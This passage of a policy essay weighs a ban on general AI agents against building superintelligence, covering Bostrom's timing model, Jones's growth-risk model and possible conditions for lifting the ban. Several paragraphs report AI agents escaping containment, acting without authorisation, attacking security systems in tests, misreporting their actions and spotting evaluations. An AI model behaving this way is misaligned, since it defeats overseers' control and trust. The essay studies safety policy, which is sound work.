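The most obvious loss would be slower progress against disease and ageing. Aguirre accepts that cures would take longer without AGI and calls this "a real cost". How much longer depends on what is holding medicine back. Emilia Javorsky, a physician-scientist at the Future of Life Institute, argues in the institute's podcast episode *What AI Companies Get Wrong About Curing Cancer* that the complexity of biology, poor data and bad incentives are bigger obstacles than a shortage of intelligence. Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon* points out that discoveries require instruments, institutions and real-world data as well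 as intelligence, and doubts that cures will come as fast as Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expects.

If they are right, superintelligence would have less of an advantage over good tools, since the same clinical trials would slow both. Neither Javorsky nor Amodei is a neutral judge, because Javorsky's employer campaigns against superintelligence and Amodei's company sells advanced AI. In *F Cancer*, the psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus agrees with much, though not all, of Javorsky's essay, especially its objection to "technosolutionism".

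The argument about bottlenecks also depends on people continuing to run the slow parts. A superintelligence might design better instruments, operate thousands of laboratories and reorganise the trials. Aguirre notes that its inventions could take a long time to bring any benefit "unless we also let it take charge of many other processes". The fastest way to get the cures may therefore be to hand over the most control, which a tool-only regime exists to prevent.

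A tool-only world would still face other existential risks, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, and tools could make some of them worse. Aguirre worries that a capable, obedient AI system could replace the team of chemists that a would-be poisoner now has to hire. Tools would also help defenders, for instance by detecting attacks earlier, and it is unclear whether attackers or defenders would gain more. Some people hope a well-aligned superintelligence would reduce all these risks at once, but Aguirre finds it hard to see how more powerful systems would help, short of "putting them in charge and hoping for the best".

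A ban on general agents would also need enforcing for as long as it lasted, while the knowledge needed to break it spread. In this it would differ from eradicating a disease with a vaccine, which leaves later generations with little to do.

### The quantity b

How good a tool-only world would be, compared with the best alternative, can be expressed as a single number. Let V_T be the value of a future in which the tool-only world lasts, and V_S the value of a future in which people build superintelligence and it goes well. Both are measured from an existential catastrophe, which counts as zero. Then

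b = V_T / V_S

is the share of superintelligence's potential value that a tool-only world would secure. If b is 0.9, staying with tools forgoes a tenth of what success would bring. Whether that is a good bargain depends on how likely the attempt is to end in catastrophe.

Aguirre's "nearly all" suggests a high b, but he gives no figure. His claim is also about the benefits AI could add to today's world, whereas b is measured from catastrophe. Suppose that catastrophe scores 0, a continuation of today's world 60, a tool-only world 90 and a successful superintelligence 100. Then b is 0.9, but tools deliver only 30 of the 40 points that AI could add, or 75% of the benefits. Two people who agree on every score can still seem to disagree if they use different baselines.

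The length of the future matters even more. Suppose, for simplicity, that every year is equally good in both worlds, but that other dangers give a tool-only world a 0.1% chance of existential catastrophe each year, which a safe superintelligence would cut to 0.01%. Over the next century b is about 0.96, because both worlds would probably survive it. Over the whole future b falls to 0.1, because the tool-only world would last 1,000 years on average and the world with superintelligence 10,000. The risk figures are invented, but they show why someone thinking about their grandchildren and someone thinking about the next million years can give such different estimates of b.

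Estimates also depend on what counts as a tool. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) discusses "oracles", which would answer questions, potentially at a superintelligent level, without pursuing their own goals, and "myopic" systems, which optimise only for short-term rewards. Both have unsolved problems. If they worked and the rules allowed them, b could be close to 1. It would probably be lower under a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, unless better methods made small models very powerful, in which case the cap would no longer serve its purpose.

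Finally, people want different things from the future. Those who hope for mind uploading or the settlement of other galaxies may think tools would achieve only a small fraction of what is possible. Others, who think people should run their own affairs, might prefer the tool-only world even to a superintelligence that behaved perfectly, and so put b above 1.

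## What is lost by waiting, and by never going further?

A tool-only regime that ended in 2060 would delay by a few decades whatever good superintelligence might do. A permanent one would give up all of that good except the share b that tools could supply.

How these losses compare depends on whose interests count. If people who might live millions of years from now matter as much as anyone, almost nothing is lost by waiting, but nearly everything may be lost by never going further. For a 70-year-old, a 30-year delay is much the same as a permanent restriction, because she would probably not live to see the delay end.

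### Ten million years for one percentage point

*Astronomical Waste*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003), is the classic argument for patience, but it begins with a case for haste. It estimates how many lives humanity forgoes by not yet having settled the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. If ten billion people could live around each of its roughly 10¹³ stars, humanity loses more than ten trillion possible lives with every second of delay. If future people were simulated minds running on star-powered computers, the figure would be about 10²⁹.

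Bostrom concluded that a utilitarian who wants the largest possible total of wellbeing should care far more about safety than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay people could realistically cause would last years or decades. Suppose the settled future would run for a billion years and be equally good throughout. Starting ten million years late would lose 1% of it. An existential catastrophe would lose all of it, so reducing the risk of one by a single percentage point would gain about as much as the late start would lose. Bostrom put the acceptable delay for that reduction at "over 10 million years".

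According to the Effective Altruism Forum's topic page *Astronomical waste*, Nick Bostrom coined the phrase for the loss from expanding into space late, but other writers usually use it for the loss from never expanding. A temporary ban risks only delay, which Bostrom considers trivial by comparison.

The ten-million-year figure holds only if nothing else goes wrong in the meantime. Suppose again that other dangers carry a 0.1% chance of existential catastrophe each year. Cutting the risk from AI from 10% to 9% would then justify a wait of about 11 years rather than 11 million. Bostrom's argument still works with some discounting of future welfare, but a steady discount of 0.1% a year would shorten the justified wait just as much.

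With the same invented figure, a 50-year ban would be justified if it cut the risk from AI from 10% to about 5%. That still leaves room for a long ban, but it makes the safety of the tool-only world as important as progress on alignment. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) compared the background danger that accumulates each year with the one-off danger of launching superintelligence. He was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be "a rational gamble for humanity".

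### Stagnation as an existential catastrophe

Bostrom's 2003 definition of an existential risk covers both extinction and outcomes that would "permanently and drastically curtail" the potential of intelligent life from Earth. Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), similarly defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, so either definition can apply even if nobody dies.

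On one view, extinction would be so bad mainly because it would prevent everything that could have come afterwards. A civilisation that survived in comfort for a million years but achieved only a thousandth of what it could have would therefore have lost 99.9% of what extinction would have destroyed. The comfort would matter a great deal to the people living there but add very little to the total value.

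A tool-only world would count as such a catastrophe only if the loss were permanent and drastic. A ban that people can still repeal has not destroyed any potential, however long it has lasted. And if b is 0.9, even a permanent ban would leave most of the value intact.

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) defines an existential catastrophe differently, as an event that kills everyone or permanently reduces global welfare to about zero. A prosperous tool-only world would clearly not be a catastrophe by that definition. Calling permanent stagnation a catastrophe therefore doesn't show that b is low, because anyone who does so has already assumed it.

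### The price of a year for people alive now

Bostrom noted in 2003 that the case for waiting changes on a person-affecting view, which counts only effects on people who exist or will exist whatever we choose. People alive now can benefit from a distant golden age only if they live to see it, so someone who cares mainly about them has to weigh speed against safety.

A simple rule shows how. Let m be the share of people who die of ordinary causes each year, and p the probability that launching superintelligence now would kill everyone. Assume that a successful launch would end ordinary death. A person alive today survives an immediate launch with probability 1 − p. If the launch comes a year later, that person must first get through the year and then survive a launch whose risk has fallen by some amount Δ. Waiting gives the better chance if

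(1 − m)(1 − p + Δ) > 1 − p,

which for small values of m and Δ is roughly

Δ > m(1 − p).

About 0.75% of the world's population dies each year, or about 62 million of 8.2 billion people. At p = 10%, a launch would save 90% of those people on average, or about 55 million. Reducing the risk to everyone by about 0.7 percentage points saves about the same number, so waiting another year saves lives on balance as long as research is reducing the risk by more than that each year.

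The rule also shows when to stop waiting. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth of its remaining value each year, it drops by two percentage points in the first year, which easily justifies the wait. After about ten years the risk is 7%, and the yearly improvement no longer makes up for the deaths that occur during the wait.

The rule gives no value to the life people enjoy while they wait, although dying in a failed launch in 2045 is better than dying in one in 2030. It counts saving a child the same as saving a 90-year-old. It leaves out children born during the wait and the rising death rate of today's population as it ages. It also assumes that death ends on the day of the launch, but new treatments might take decades to test and distribute. Finally, the death rate m could fall below 0.75% during the wait. If AI tools improved medicine enough to halve it, each further year of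 waiting would mean half as many deaths.

### Bostrom's surgery

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, works out a fuller version of this calculation. He argues that building superintelligence is better compared to a dangerous operation for severe heart disease than to Russian roulette, the common comparison. The patient might die during the operation but will certainly die without it, and might do well to wait for a better surgeon.

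He starts with a choice between launching now and never launching. Without superintelligence, people have 40 years left on average. If it succeeds, they face the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for as long as they live, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching with a probability x of killing everyone then lengthens the average life if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

or x below about 97%. This startling figure comes almost entirely from the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

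*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* then allows for safety improving over time. The table shows the best length of wait in some of its cases, with future years counted in full.

| Yearly fall in risk, as a share of what remains | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once |
| 1% | Launch at once | Launch at once | 14.3 years |
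| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Long waits make sense only between the extremes. Fast progress soon does its work, and very slow progress isn't worth the deaths it costs.

For a risk that starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, Bostrom gets a delay of eight months, while the simple rule gave ten years. The difference is mainly due to his assumption that a constant 2.5% of people die each year, which he chose because it gives an average of 40 remaining years of life. But real deaths are concentrated in old age, and his own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 0.75% of the population a year. If a successful launch would rejuvenate everyone still alive, the loss from a short delay depends on how many people die during it, and his model has more than three times as many deaths as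 it should. The gap narrows for longer delays as today's population ages. Even so, many of the delays in the table are probably too short, given his own assumptions about what superintelligence could do.

The results are also sensitive to how people value the future. If the risk stays at 50% and future years count in full, the best choice is to launch at once. If people discount the future by 3% a year, the best choice is never to launch. If they also expect life after superintelligence to be twice as good as life now, launching at once is best again. Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers, and says that the analysis does not by itself support any policy.

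Bostrom expects safety research to speed up greatly once developers have a finished system that they can examine, test under controlled conditions and use as a research assistant, then slow again as they run out of easier problems. On those assumptions, a pause is most useful just after AGI exists and before anyone deploys it widely, and it should often last months or a few years. He summarises this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". A ban on general agents would stop development well before AGI, when he thinks each year of delay adds less safety.

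That advice assumes that the last-minute pause will be possible. Developers who have just won a race would have to stop voluntarily, or governments would have to make them, and the finished system would have to stay contained while its makers studied it. After the escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026, it seems rather optimistic to assume that containment would hold.

### Who can afford to wait

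The launch date that is best for "existing people" as a group is not best for all of them. Someone who is old or gravely ill has little to lose from a failed launch and may not survive a delay, while a healthy 20-year-old can wait for decades. Bostrom points out that people in poverty also have more to gain from a large improvement in living standards, and argues that giving extra weight to the worst off would favour an earlier launch.

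Bostrom considers an opposing view, which he calls the "full cup", that dying before about 70 is bad but living far beyond it is not much better. Anyone who held this view would wait considerably longer, since the young would be risking their normal span for extra centuries of little value. Bostrom rejects it because he thinks people undervalue late life by associating it with illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might remove.

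Better medicine developed without AGI would change the calculation for nearly everyone. Bostrom says that if people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years even without AGI, it might make sense to launch in 50 years, when the risk would be minimal. In the LessWrong comments on *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, one reader complained that Bostrom had modelled this possibility only as a variation and never estimated its probability. The possibility is central to a tool-only regime, because such a regime would permit narrow AI for biology. Old people would sacrifice much less under a ban that came with a large programme of research on ageing than under a ban alone.

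### Growth against risk

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, reaches a more cautious result by asking what superintelligence is worth in money. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), he imagines an AI that raises consumption by 10% for each year people run it but has a fixed chance of ending the world each year, and he asks how long they should run it.

To compare income with survival, he notes that Americans act as though a year of life were worth about $250,000, or six times average consumption of $40,000. A 1% annual risk of extinction therefore costs each of them the equivalent of 6% of a year's consumption. That is less than the 10% gain from the AI, so they should run it. If the annual risk is 2%, the cost is 12%, and they should switch it off immediately.

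As people become richer, staying alive becomes more valuable relative to further consumption, so at some point they should stop running the AI, even at the lower risk. The right time depends on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks. With logarithmic utility, where each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, they should run the AI for 40 years, by which time consumption would have risen 55-fold and the accumulated chance of extinction would be one in three. If the benefit shrinks faster (a risk-aversion coefficient of 2 instead of 1), they should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up by 57% and a total extinction risk of 4%.

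In that second case wellbeing has an upper limit, so even infinite wealth would justify only a modest risk. Jones made up the 1% and 2% risks for illustration, but the conclusion doesn't depend on them. People in rich countries have little reason to risk their lives to become richer, although he notes that the poor might reasonably feel otherwise.

Jones identifies medicine as the exception. Longer lives are "in the same units" as existential risk, and extra years of life do not lose value as quickly as extra consumption does. In his model, AI that greatly reduced mortality could make large risks acceptable, even to people who care about the future. So although their headline numbers differ, Jones and Bostrom agree that the case for taking big risks soon comes mostly from ageing and disease.

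In Jones's simple model, AI cannot become safer with time, so the model can show when to stop but not whether to wait. Houlden's extension, *‘The AI Dilemma’*, adds the option of pausing. A correction in August 2025 fixed a coding error in the first version and showed that pausing is optimal for some parameter values.

Jones also assumes that a world without the dangerous AI is perfectly safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner dispute this for technology in general. They distinguish state risk, which recurs every year at a given level of technology, from transition risk, which comes with inventing something new and disappears once it is established (Goff 2025). Nuclear arsenals, for example, pose a state risk. If the annual risk is 0.1%, a society that stays at that level for a century faces a total risk of about 9.5%, while one that moves to a safer level after 50 years faces about 5%.

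Trammell and Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that faster growth reduces total risk in two ways. It shortens the time spent at each dangerous level, and it makes societies rich enough to want to spend more on safety. Risk could then rise and later fall as incomes grow, as some kinds of pollution have. They allowed for exceptions where policy fails badly or the acceleration itself creates danger. In the December 2025 version, they concluded that the growth rate which minimises risk is typically positive and "may easily be high".

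This is a good argument against freezing all technology, but only a limited one against a tool-only regime. The 2024 result concerns an acceleration that affects every sector alike. A ban on general agents would hold back one technology while vaccines, clean energy and AI tools continued to improve, so a society under the ban could still escape many state risks through growth. Superintelligence is mostly a transition risk, and hurrying towards it doesn't obviously make the transition safer. Readers have also questioned how much models of this kind can show. *Existential risk and growth deep dive 2*, a critique of Aschenbrenner's earlier solo version, found strong objections to that version and advised people not to change their views much because of it.

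The argument is stronger against a permanent ban. Any state risk that tools could not remove would keep accumulating, and over a long enough period even a small one becomes a near certainty.

### When "never" would be the better choice

Permanent renunciation needs a separate comparison, because no amount of safety progress will ever bring the benefits. Score an existential catastrophe 0, a successful superintelligence 1 and a permanent tool-only world b. Let p* be the lowest risk of catastrophe that any amount of waiting and research could achieve. Lifting the ban at that point is worth 1 − p* on average, so renouncing for ever is better only if

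b > 1 − p*.

If tools would secure 90% of the value, restricting AI to them permanently is the better choice if the risk of going further can never fall below, say, 15%, but the worse choice if researchers can reduce it to 5%.

In the earlier example where b fell to 0.1 over the whole future, lifting the ban would be better than renunciation even with an 85% chance of catastrophe. People who care about the very long run see the least harm in a delay, but for the same reason they have the most to lose from a permanent ban. Bostrom's 97% comes from the same comparison for people alive now, measured in years of life. His b is about 0.03, because forty years is about 3% of 1,400.

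Nobody knows p* yet, which favours keeping the choice open. Suppose b is 0.9, and p* is equally likely to turn out to be 2% or 30%. Renouncing now is worth 0.90. Promising now to lift the ban at p*, whatever it proves to be, is worth 0.84. Finding out p* before choosing is worth 0.94, because people would go ahead if it were 2% and stay with tools if it were 30%.

But the advantage of keeping the choice open is fairly small, and it depends on governments judging well. If they would wrongly lift the ban half the time in the dangerous case, keeping the choice open would be worth only 0.89, slightly less than renouncing at the start. Someone with little faith in future governments could therefore prefer "never" while accepting that superintelligence might one day be safe.

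### Objections to the arithmetic

All these comparisons treat the future as a quantity to maximise, and many people reject that. On a person-affecting view, failing to create the trillions of people who might have lived around distant stars wrongs no one, because they never exist. This removes the largest loss from renunciation, but people alive now would still lose whatever superintelligence could have done for them. Anyone who defends "never" on these grounds must also think that tools could provide most of those benefits, or that an extra thousand years of life is worth much less than 25 times an extra forty. Many people do seem to hold the second view. Bostrom concedes that few would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and immediate death.

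An objection based on rights goes further. A doctor may not kill one healthy patient to save two others, even though more people would survive. On this view, there is an important difference between letting people die of old age and killing them in a failed launch, but the waiting rule counts these as equal losses. The average also doesn't show who dies. Bostrom notes that p can stand for the expected fraction of humanity killed, so his simplest model would favour a launch that was certain to kill most people if the survivors lived long enough. That model compares only average life expectancies, and he introduces later models partly to account for how gains and losses are distributed.

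The surgery comparison breaks down at the same place. A surgeon needs the patient's consent, and humanity is not a single patient who can give it. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Häggström complains that Bostrom says nothing about this. Häggström thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes such a step, though he does not insist on unanimity, which would amount to a complete ban. He also doubts that Bostrom's sums reflect what people want. He expects that most people would not accept a 95%, 20% or even 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in exchange for a life of a thousand years. The Future of Life Institute's poll suggests that an early gamble does not currently have majority support, at least in the United States.

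Even if everyone alive consented to the risk, people not yet born would have no say. A critic on LessWrong asked readers to apply Bostrom's analysis to an earlier generation. People in 1900 had shorter lives and more to gain, so by this reasoning they should have accepted an even higher chance of extinction, and if humanity had died out, nobody born since would have existed. Bostrom had already said in the same discussion that he regards the person-affecting view as one voice that deserves a hearing in a "moral parliament", not as the whole truth. He replied to the critic that governments already come closer to serving their current citizens than to weighing all possible future people equally. That is probably true, but governments' indifference to the far future does not mean they are willing to risk it.

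Finally, a superintelligence that worked as intended might deserve a score below 1. Several of the LessWrong commenters worried that it would serve a few powerful people, who could keep everyone else in permanent servitude. Others answered that nobody would have an economic reason to exploit people once machines did everything better, and were told that some people enjoy domination for its own sake. If successful launches score s on average instead of 1, renunciation is better when b exceeds (1 − p*)s. With b at 0.9 and p* at 5%, lowering s from 1 to 0.9 is enough to make "never" the better choice. Outcomes worse than extinction would have negative scores and lower s further.

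The principle that no generation may gamble for all the others also limits how permanent a ban may be. People who launched superintelligence and failed would have decided for everyone who came later. So would people who made a ban irreversible, if the tool-only world turned out to be much poorer than expected. A ban that later generations can lift leaves the decision to them, although it does nothing for those who die while it is in force.

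## What would have to be true before the restriction was lifted?

Nobody has written an exit condition for a tool-only regime that is both precise enough to apply and closely tied to safety. The most precise one is in the American bill, whose pause would end once a department was fully staffed and its rules were in place, but a government could meet that condition without learning anything about how to control AI. The conditions that concern safety, such as the Statement on Superintelligence's "broad scientific consensus", leave most of the hard choices to whoever applies them.

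### The conditions on offer

The Statement's signatories want scientific consensus and public support. Scher and colleagues at MIRI suggest that governments might lift the restrictions once alignment researchers had spent years successfully solving problems in their field, and experts agreed that the resulting methods would work on superintelligence. Governments would also need strong controls on misuse and proliferation, and a globally monitored project to develop superintelligence cautiously. World leaders might add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power. Scher and colleagues write only that the conditions "may include" these, and that the details "remain open to debate".

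The years-long record usefully adds to the Statement's consensus, because researchers can agree on a method that later fails. But they would have built that record on systems the restriction permitted.

ControlAI describes research to be done but sets no test for when it is finished. In the last phase of *A Narrow Path*, scientists would develop "a robust science and metrology of intelligence" (metrology is the science of measurement), along with AI engineering that is safe by design. The aim seems to be for engineers to be able to predict what an AI system can do before they build it, as they can calculate the load a bridge will bear.

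OpenAI has proposed two conditions much like the Statement's. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks* quotes a company post on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors. OpenAI wrote that developers should not pursue a fully autonomous version "unless and until it can be done safely", and that the decision must also depend on "informed democratic choices". So a leading developer and the campaigners who want to ban superintelligence both ask for safety and public consent, though they would probably disagree about when those conditions had been met.

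### Finke's four tests

Finke considers a treaty between China and the NATO countries that caps the computation used in a training run, and compares possible conditions for raising the cap. The signatories would raise it one step each time a condition was met.

A good condition for lifting the restriction is accurate, meaning that it is met when, and only when, the risk has fallen. It should stay accurate even if companies try to meet it without making anything safer, or opponents try to stop anyone from meeting it. It is also verifiable, so all the signatories can tell whether it has been met and trust the evidence. It preserves sovereignty by leaving a state some way out if it changes its mind about AI, and it has precedent in treaties that worked.

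Finke ranks accuracy first, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. This order assumes that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s. Less fearful governments would care more about sovereignty and precedent.

| Type of condition | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
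| Fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A single worldwide AI project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Better preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions to be specified later | N/A | High | N/A | Medium |

"Preparedness" covers both safety research and society's readiness for advanced AI, and it is the only type with a high grade for accuracy. But the category includes everything from a vote of experts to a mathematical proof, and Finke doesn't recommend a particular version or think any of them would be enough alone. So the high grade applies to a condition that nobody has drafted, and a vote among badly chosen experts would surely deserve a lower one.

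The medium grade for the accuracy of "no AI-related incidents" also looks too high. Finke calls a clean record weak evidence and doubts it would show that development beyond the cap was safe. Someone who wanted to keep the cap could cause an incident on purpose, and a company that wanted to raise it could look for incidents less carefully. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, while conducting a broad review of what its models had done. A less thorough review might have produced a better record. The high grade for verifiability is doubtful too, since officials would have to decide whether those cases were one incident or more than a hundred.

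For a treaty with no exit condition, Finke grades precedent as medium in the table but low in the accompanying text. Medium is easier to defend, since the surveyed treaties also lack such conditions and the UN Charter has no termination provision. Under international law, the parties can still end such a treaty by unanimous consent. In limited cases, a state can also invoke an unforeseen, fundamental change of circumstances. Finke's example is a country outside the treaty gaining a realistic chance of developing more advanced AI than the signatories have.

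A global project, which is also on MIRI's list, would remove the pressure of competition, but its managers would still have to decide when a more powerful system was safe to build.

Finke recommends that states restrict AI first and have a new organisation propose the conditions for lifting the restriction while it is in force. The model for this is the Vienna Convention of 1985, which committed states to research on the ozone layer and led to binding limits in the Montreal Protocol two years later. The organisation could observe how safety research fared under the restriction before deciding what to require. The drawback is that governments would sign without knowing what they would later have to show.

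### Evidence about systems that nobody may build

Any technical condition would be hard to verify because regulators want evidence about forbidden systems but can examine only permitted ones. Scher and colleagues expect much tougher alignment problems to appear only at levels of ability where humanity could not recover from a failure. If they are right, an alignment method could work perfectly on every permitted system and still fail on the first system at that level.

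*Mathematical proof* would give the most certainty. Finke summarises an agenda by Tegmark and Omohundro in which a proof about the algorithm inside a network might rule out harmful output or cap its probability. A regulator would only have to run a proof-checking program, which is very hard to fool.

A developer could game a requirement to prove a system safe by proving something too narrow. A valid proof that a system will never print the recipe for any of 500 listed poisons gives no protection against a poison that isn't on the list. A proof about a small model that the restriction permits also wouldn't cover a larger one. The method might carry over, but it starts from a trained network, so developers would have to train the forbidden system before they could prove anything about it. Finke cites Dalrymple and colleagues' *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) for a wider survey of such approaches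 and notes that many people in AI development treat provably safe AI as intractable.

*Adversarial testing* is much closer to current practice. Testers try to make a system misbehave, and the regulator counts how often they succeed. In Finke's example, an experiment reported in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), testers with good incentives spent a total of 3,000 hours trying to extract harmful answers on ten test cases. Many succeeded on some, but none succeeded on all ten. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. The system would have met a condition based on the first group's results.

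Even if a system passes n independent tests without a failure, we can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/n. After 3,000 clean tests, it might still fail once in every 1,000 tasks. At that rate, agents that did a million tasks a day between them would fail 1,000 times a day. This calculation also assumes that the system behaves the same way in tests as in use, which it may not if it can tell the difference. OpenAI's training guidelines recommend tracking whether models recognise that they are being tested, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

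Test results may not carry over from one version of a model to the next. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes tests that tempted models to attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing their assigned task. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of the tests in one simulated environment. GPT-6 Astra never did, and OpenAI called it "our most aligned model to date". Within a month, OpenAI had scrapped the release of its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. That model was less honest about what it had done and more inclined to push ahead without permission, according to reporting quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. Testing caught the problem before release, but if alignment can get worse between consecutive versions, good results from AI systems allowed under the restriction are a weak reason to trust a superintelligence.

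*Interpretability* research examines how a network works internally. One ambitious goal is to list all the concepts, or "features", that a network uses and to explain its outputs in terms of them. Finke suggests requiring that an exhaustive list of intelligible features can explain the outputs of any model above some level of ability. In practice a regulator would probably measure how much of the model's behaviour the list accounts for. A model could score 99% even if the list missed a tendency to deceive. Developers could also raise the score by using vague labels, such as "computer security" for a feature that might be active in both defence and attack.

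Unlike testing, this approach might reveal a dangerous goal that the system had never acted on. That makes it the most promising of these conditions for judging stronger systems. Still, a more capable network would presumably use concepts that a weaker one lacked, so researchers would have to make a new list for each system. They also have no agreed way to turn the goal into a precise test.

Safety cases combine several kinds of evidence. As Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) explain in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, a safety case is a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context, and safety-critical industries have long used them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes them as one way for AI developers to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. For example, a developer might argue that an agent could not leave its isolated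 computer, and that monitors would catch it if it tried. The developer would have to support both claims, and a reviewer would look for gaps.

The obvious weakness is that the developer writes the argument and chooses the evidence. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, tries to correct for this with guidelines for reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model tries out actions and developers reward the successful ones. According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, someone from another team must write a dissenting report, and the team responsible for the training must reply. Any senior leader reviewing the case can veto the run. OpenAI must also have a plan ready to stop all the affected training if someone discovers a flaw that undermines the case. An exit condition could usefully copy that last rule, so that governments could restore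 a limit if the evidence for raising it proved wrong.

A safety case applies to one system in one setting, so it is better suited to approving systems one by one than to lifting the restriction all at once. It also doesn't solve the problem of judging stronger systems by weaker ones. OpenAI regards safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and concedes that they are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because AI systems become complex in new ways at each level of capability.

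Raising the limit in small steps would at least mean extrapolating less from the evidence each time. A government that tripled a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP at each step would pass 10²⁷ on the seventh, and could study the new systems after each one. But every step would carry a small risk. If each had a 2% chance of letting through a disastrous system, the total risk over seven steps would be about 13%.

### Turning "broad scientific consensus" into a rule

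A regulator applying the Statement's first condition would have to decide whom to ask, what to ask them, how many must agree and for how long. The same opinions can count as a consensus for lifting the ban or for keeping it, depending on those choices.

Suppose the restriction could be lifted once 60% of researchers at leading AI conferences put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, below 10%. Researchers would have met that condition before anyone proposed the ban. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of such researchers put the chance at 10% or more if AI came to outperform humans at all tasks, which leaves 62% who put it lower. MIRI uses the survey as evidence that the field is worried, but under this rule the same result would justify lifting the restriction.

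The problem is mostly with the question. Few people would call a 9% chance of extinction safe, so a stricter rule might set the limit at 1% or 0.1%. Another difficulty is that the Statement requires consensus that superintelligence "will be done" safely, not just that it can be. Scientists might agree that a safe method exists but doubt that a company in a hurry would use it.

Some people object to asking for proof at all. Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst, said he would have kept silent if the Statement had simply opposed superintelligence for ever. He objected to "until proven safe", his paraphrase of the condition, because he could not see how existing research would proceed under it. Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes the exchange in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, signed the Statement but doubts that anyone can ever prove a superintelligence safe. He would settle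 for reducing the risk to an acceptable level, which is more realistic but requires somebody to choose that level.

Finke considers having a council of experts compare the likelihood of catastrophe over, say, 25 years with the agreement in place and without it. As printed, Finke's rule would end the agreement if the risk were substantially lower with it in place, which is presumably the reverse of what Finke means. The corrected rule would end the agreement once it no longer reduced the risk by much. But if secret projects had made the agreement nearly useless, the two risks would be almost equal, and the rule would end the agreement when the danger was greatest.

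Alternatively, the council could judge whether researchers had solved a fixed list of problems, like the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. This would make it easier to tell whether the condition had been met, but the drafters would have to know in advance which problems mattered.

The choice of voters can matter as much as the question. If 70% of 900 general AI researchers and 30% of 100 alignment specialists think it is safe to proceed, 66% of the combined group is in favour. That passes a 60% threshold but narrowly fails a two-thirds threshold, and it clearly fails a rule that requires a majority in each group. The specialists know more about the problem, but they may also have chosen their field because they were already worried. Many of the others may work for companies that would profit from a yes vote.

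People in the industry may think differently. In the Future of Life Institute's poll, reported in full in Bryson Gillette Insights' *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), 52% of people working in AI or machine learning supported unrestricted development, a higher share than in any other group listed. But the group was probably small, and heavy regulation was still its most popular option, so this result too depends on the question asked.

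The required duration matters because polls fluctuate. Suppose support for lifting the ban stays at 65% of scientists, the rule requires two-thirds, and officials poll a new random sample of 500 each year. Chance alone would put the result above two-thirds about one year in five. Over ten years, the chance of at least one such result is about 90%, while the chance of three in a row is about 6%. A rule that accepts a single result is therefore much weaker than it looks, because supporters of lifting the ban can keep polling until they get the one they need.

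The opposite mistake is to require near-unanimity. With a 95% threshold, 26 dissenters out of 500 could keep the ban in place indefinitely, and scientific fields often have that many dissenters.

### What would count as public buy-in?

For the poll released with the Statement, the research firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 American adults in September and October 2025. Hardin reports that 64% wanted no superintelligence before scientists agree that it is safe. That figure combines the 30% who said nobody should ever develop it with the roughly 34% who wanted to wait for confirmation that it was safe, so nearly half of the apparent support for a conditional ban came from people who preferred a permanent one.

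The 5% said to support the status quo is similarly narrow. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), this is the share who wanted development "as quickly as possible". Adding those who would have let it continue through normal business processes brings the total to 16%. Another 16% were ambiguous.

These answers suggest how the public might respond if scientists reached a consensus. If everyone who wanted confirmation accepted it, and everyone already in favour stayed in favour, support would be about 50%. Winning over all the ambiguous respondents would raise it to about 66%. If "strong public buy-in" meant a simple majority, it could therefore come quite soon after the scientists agreed, but a three-quarters threshold could be met only if some of the people who said "never" changed their minds.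 They might, since few respondents can have thought hard about what they would want in that situation.

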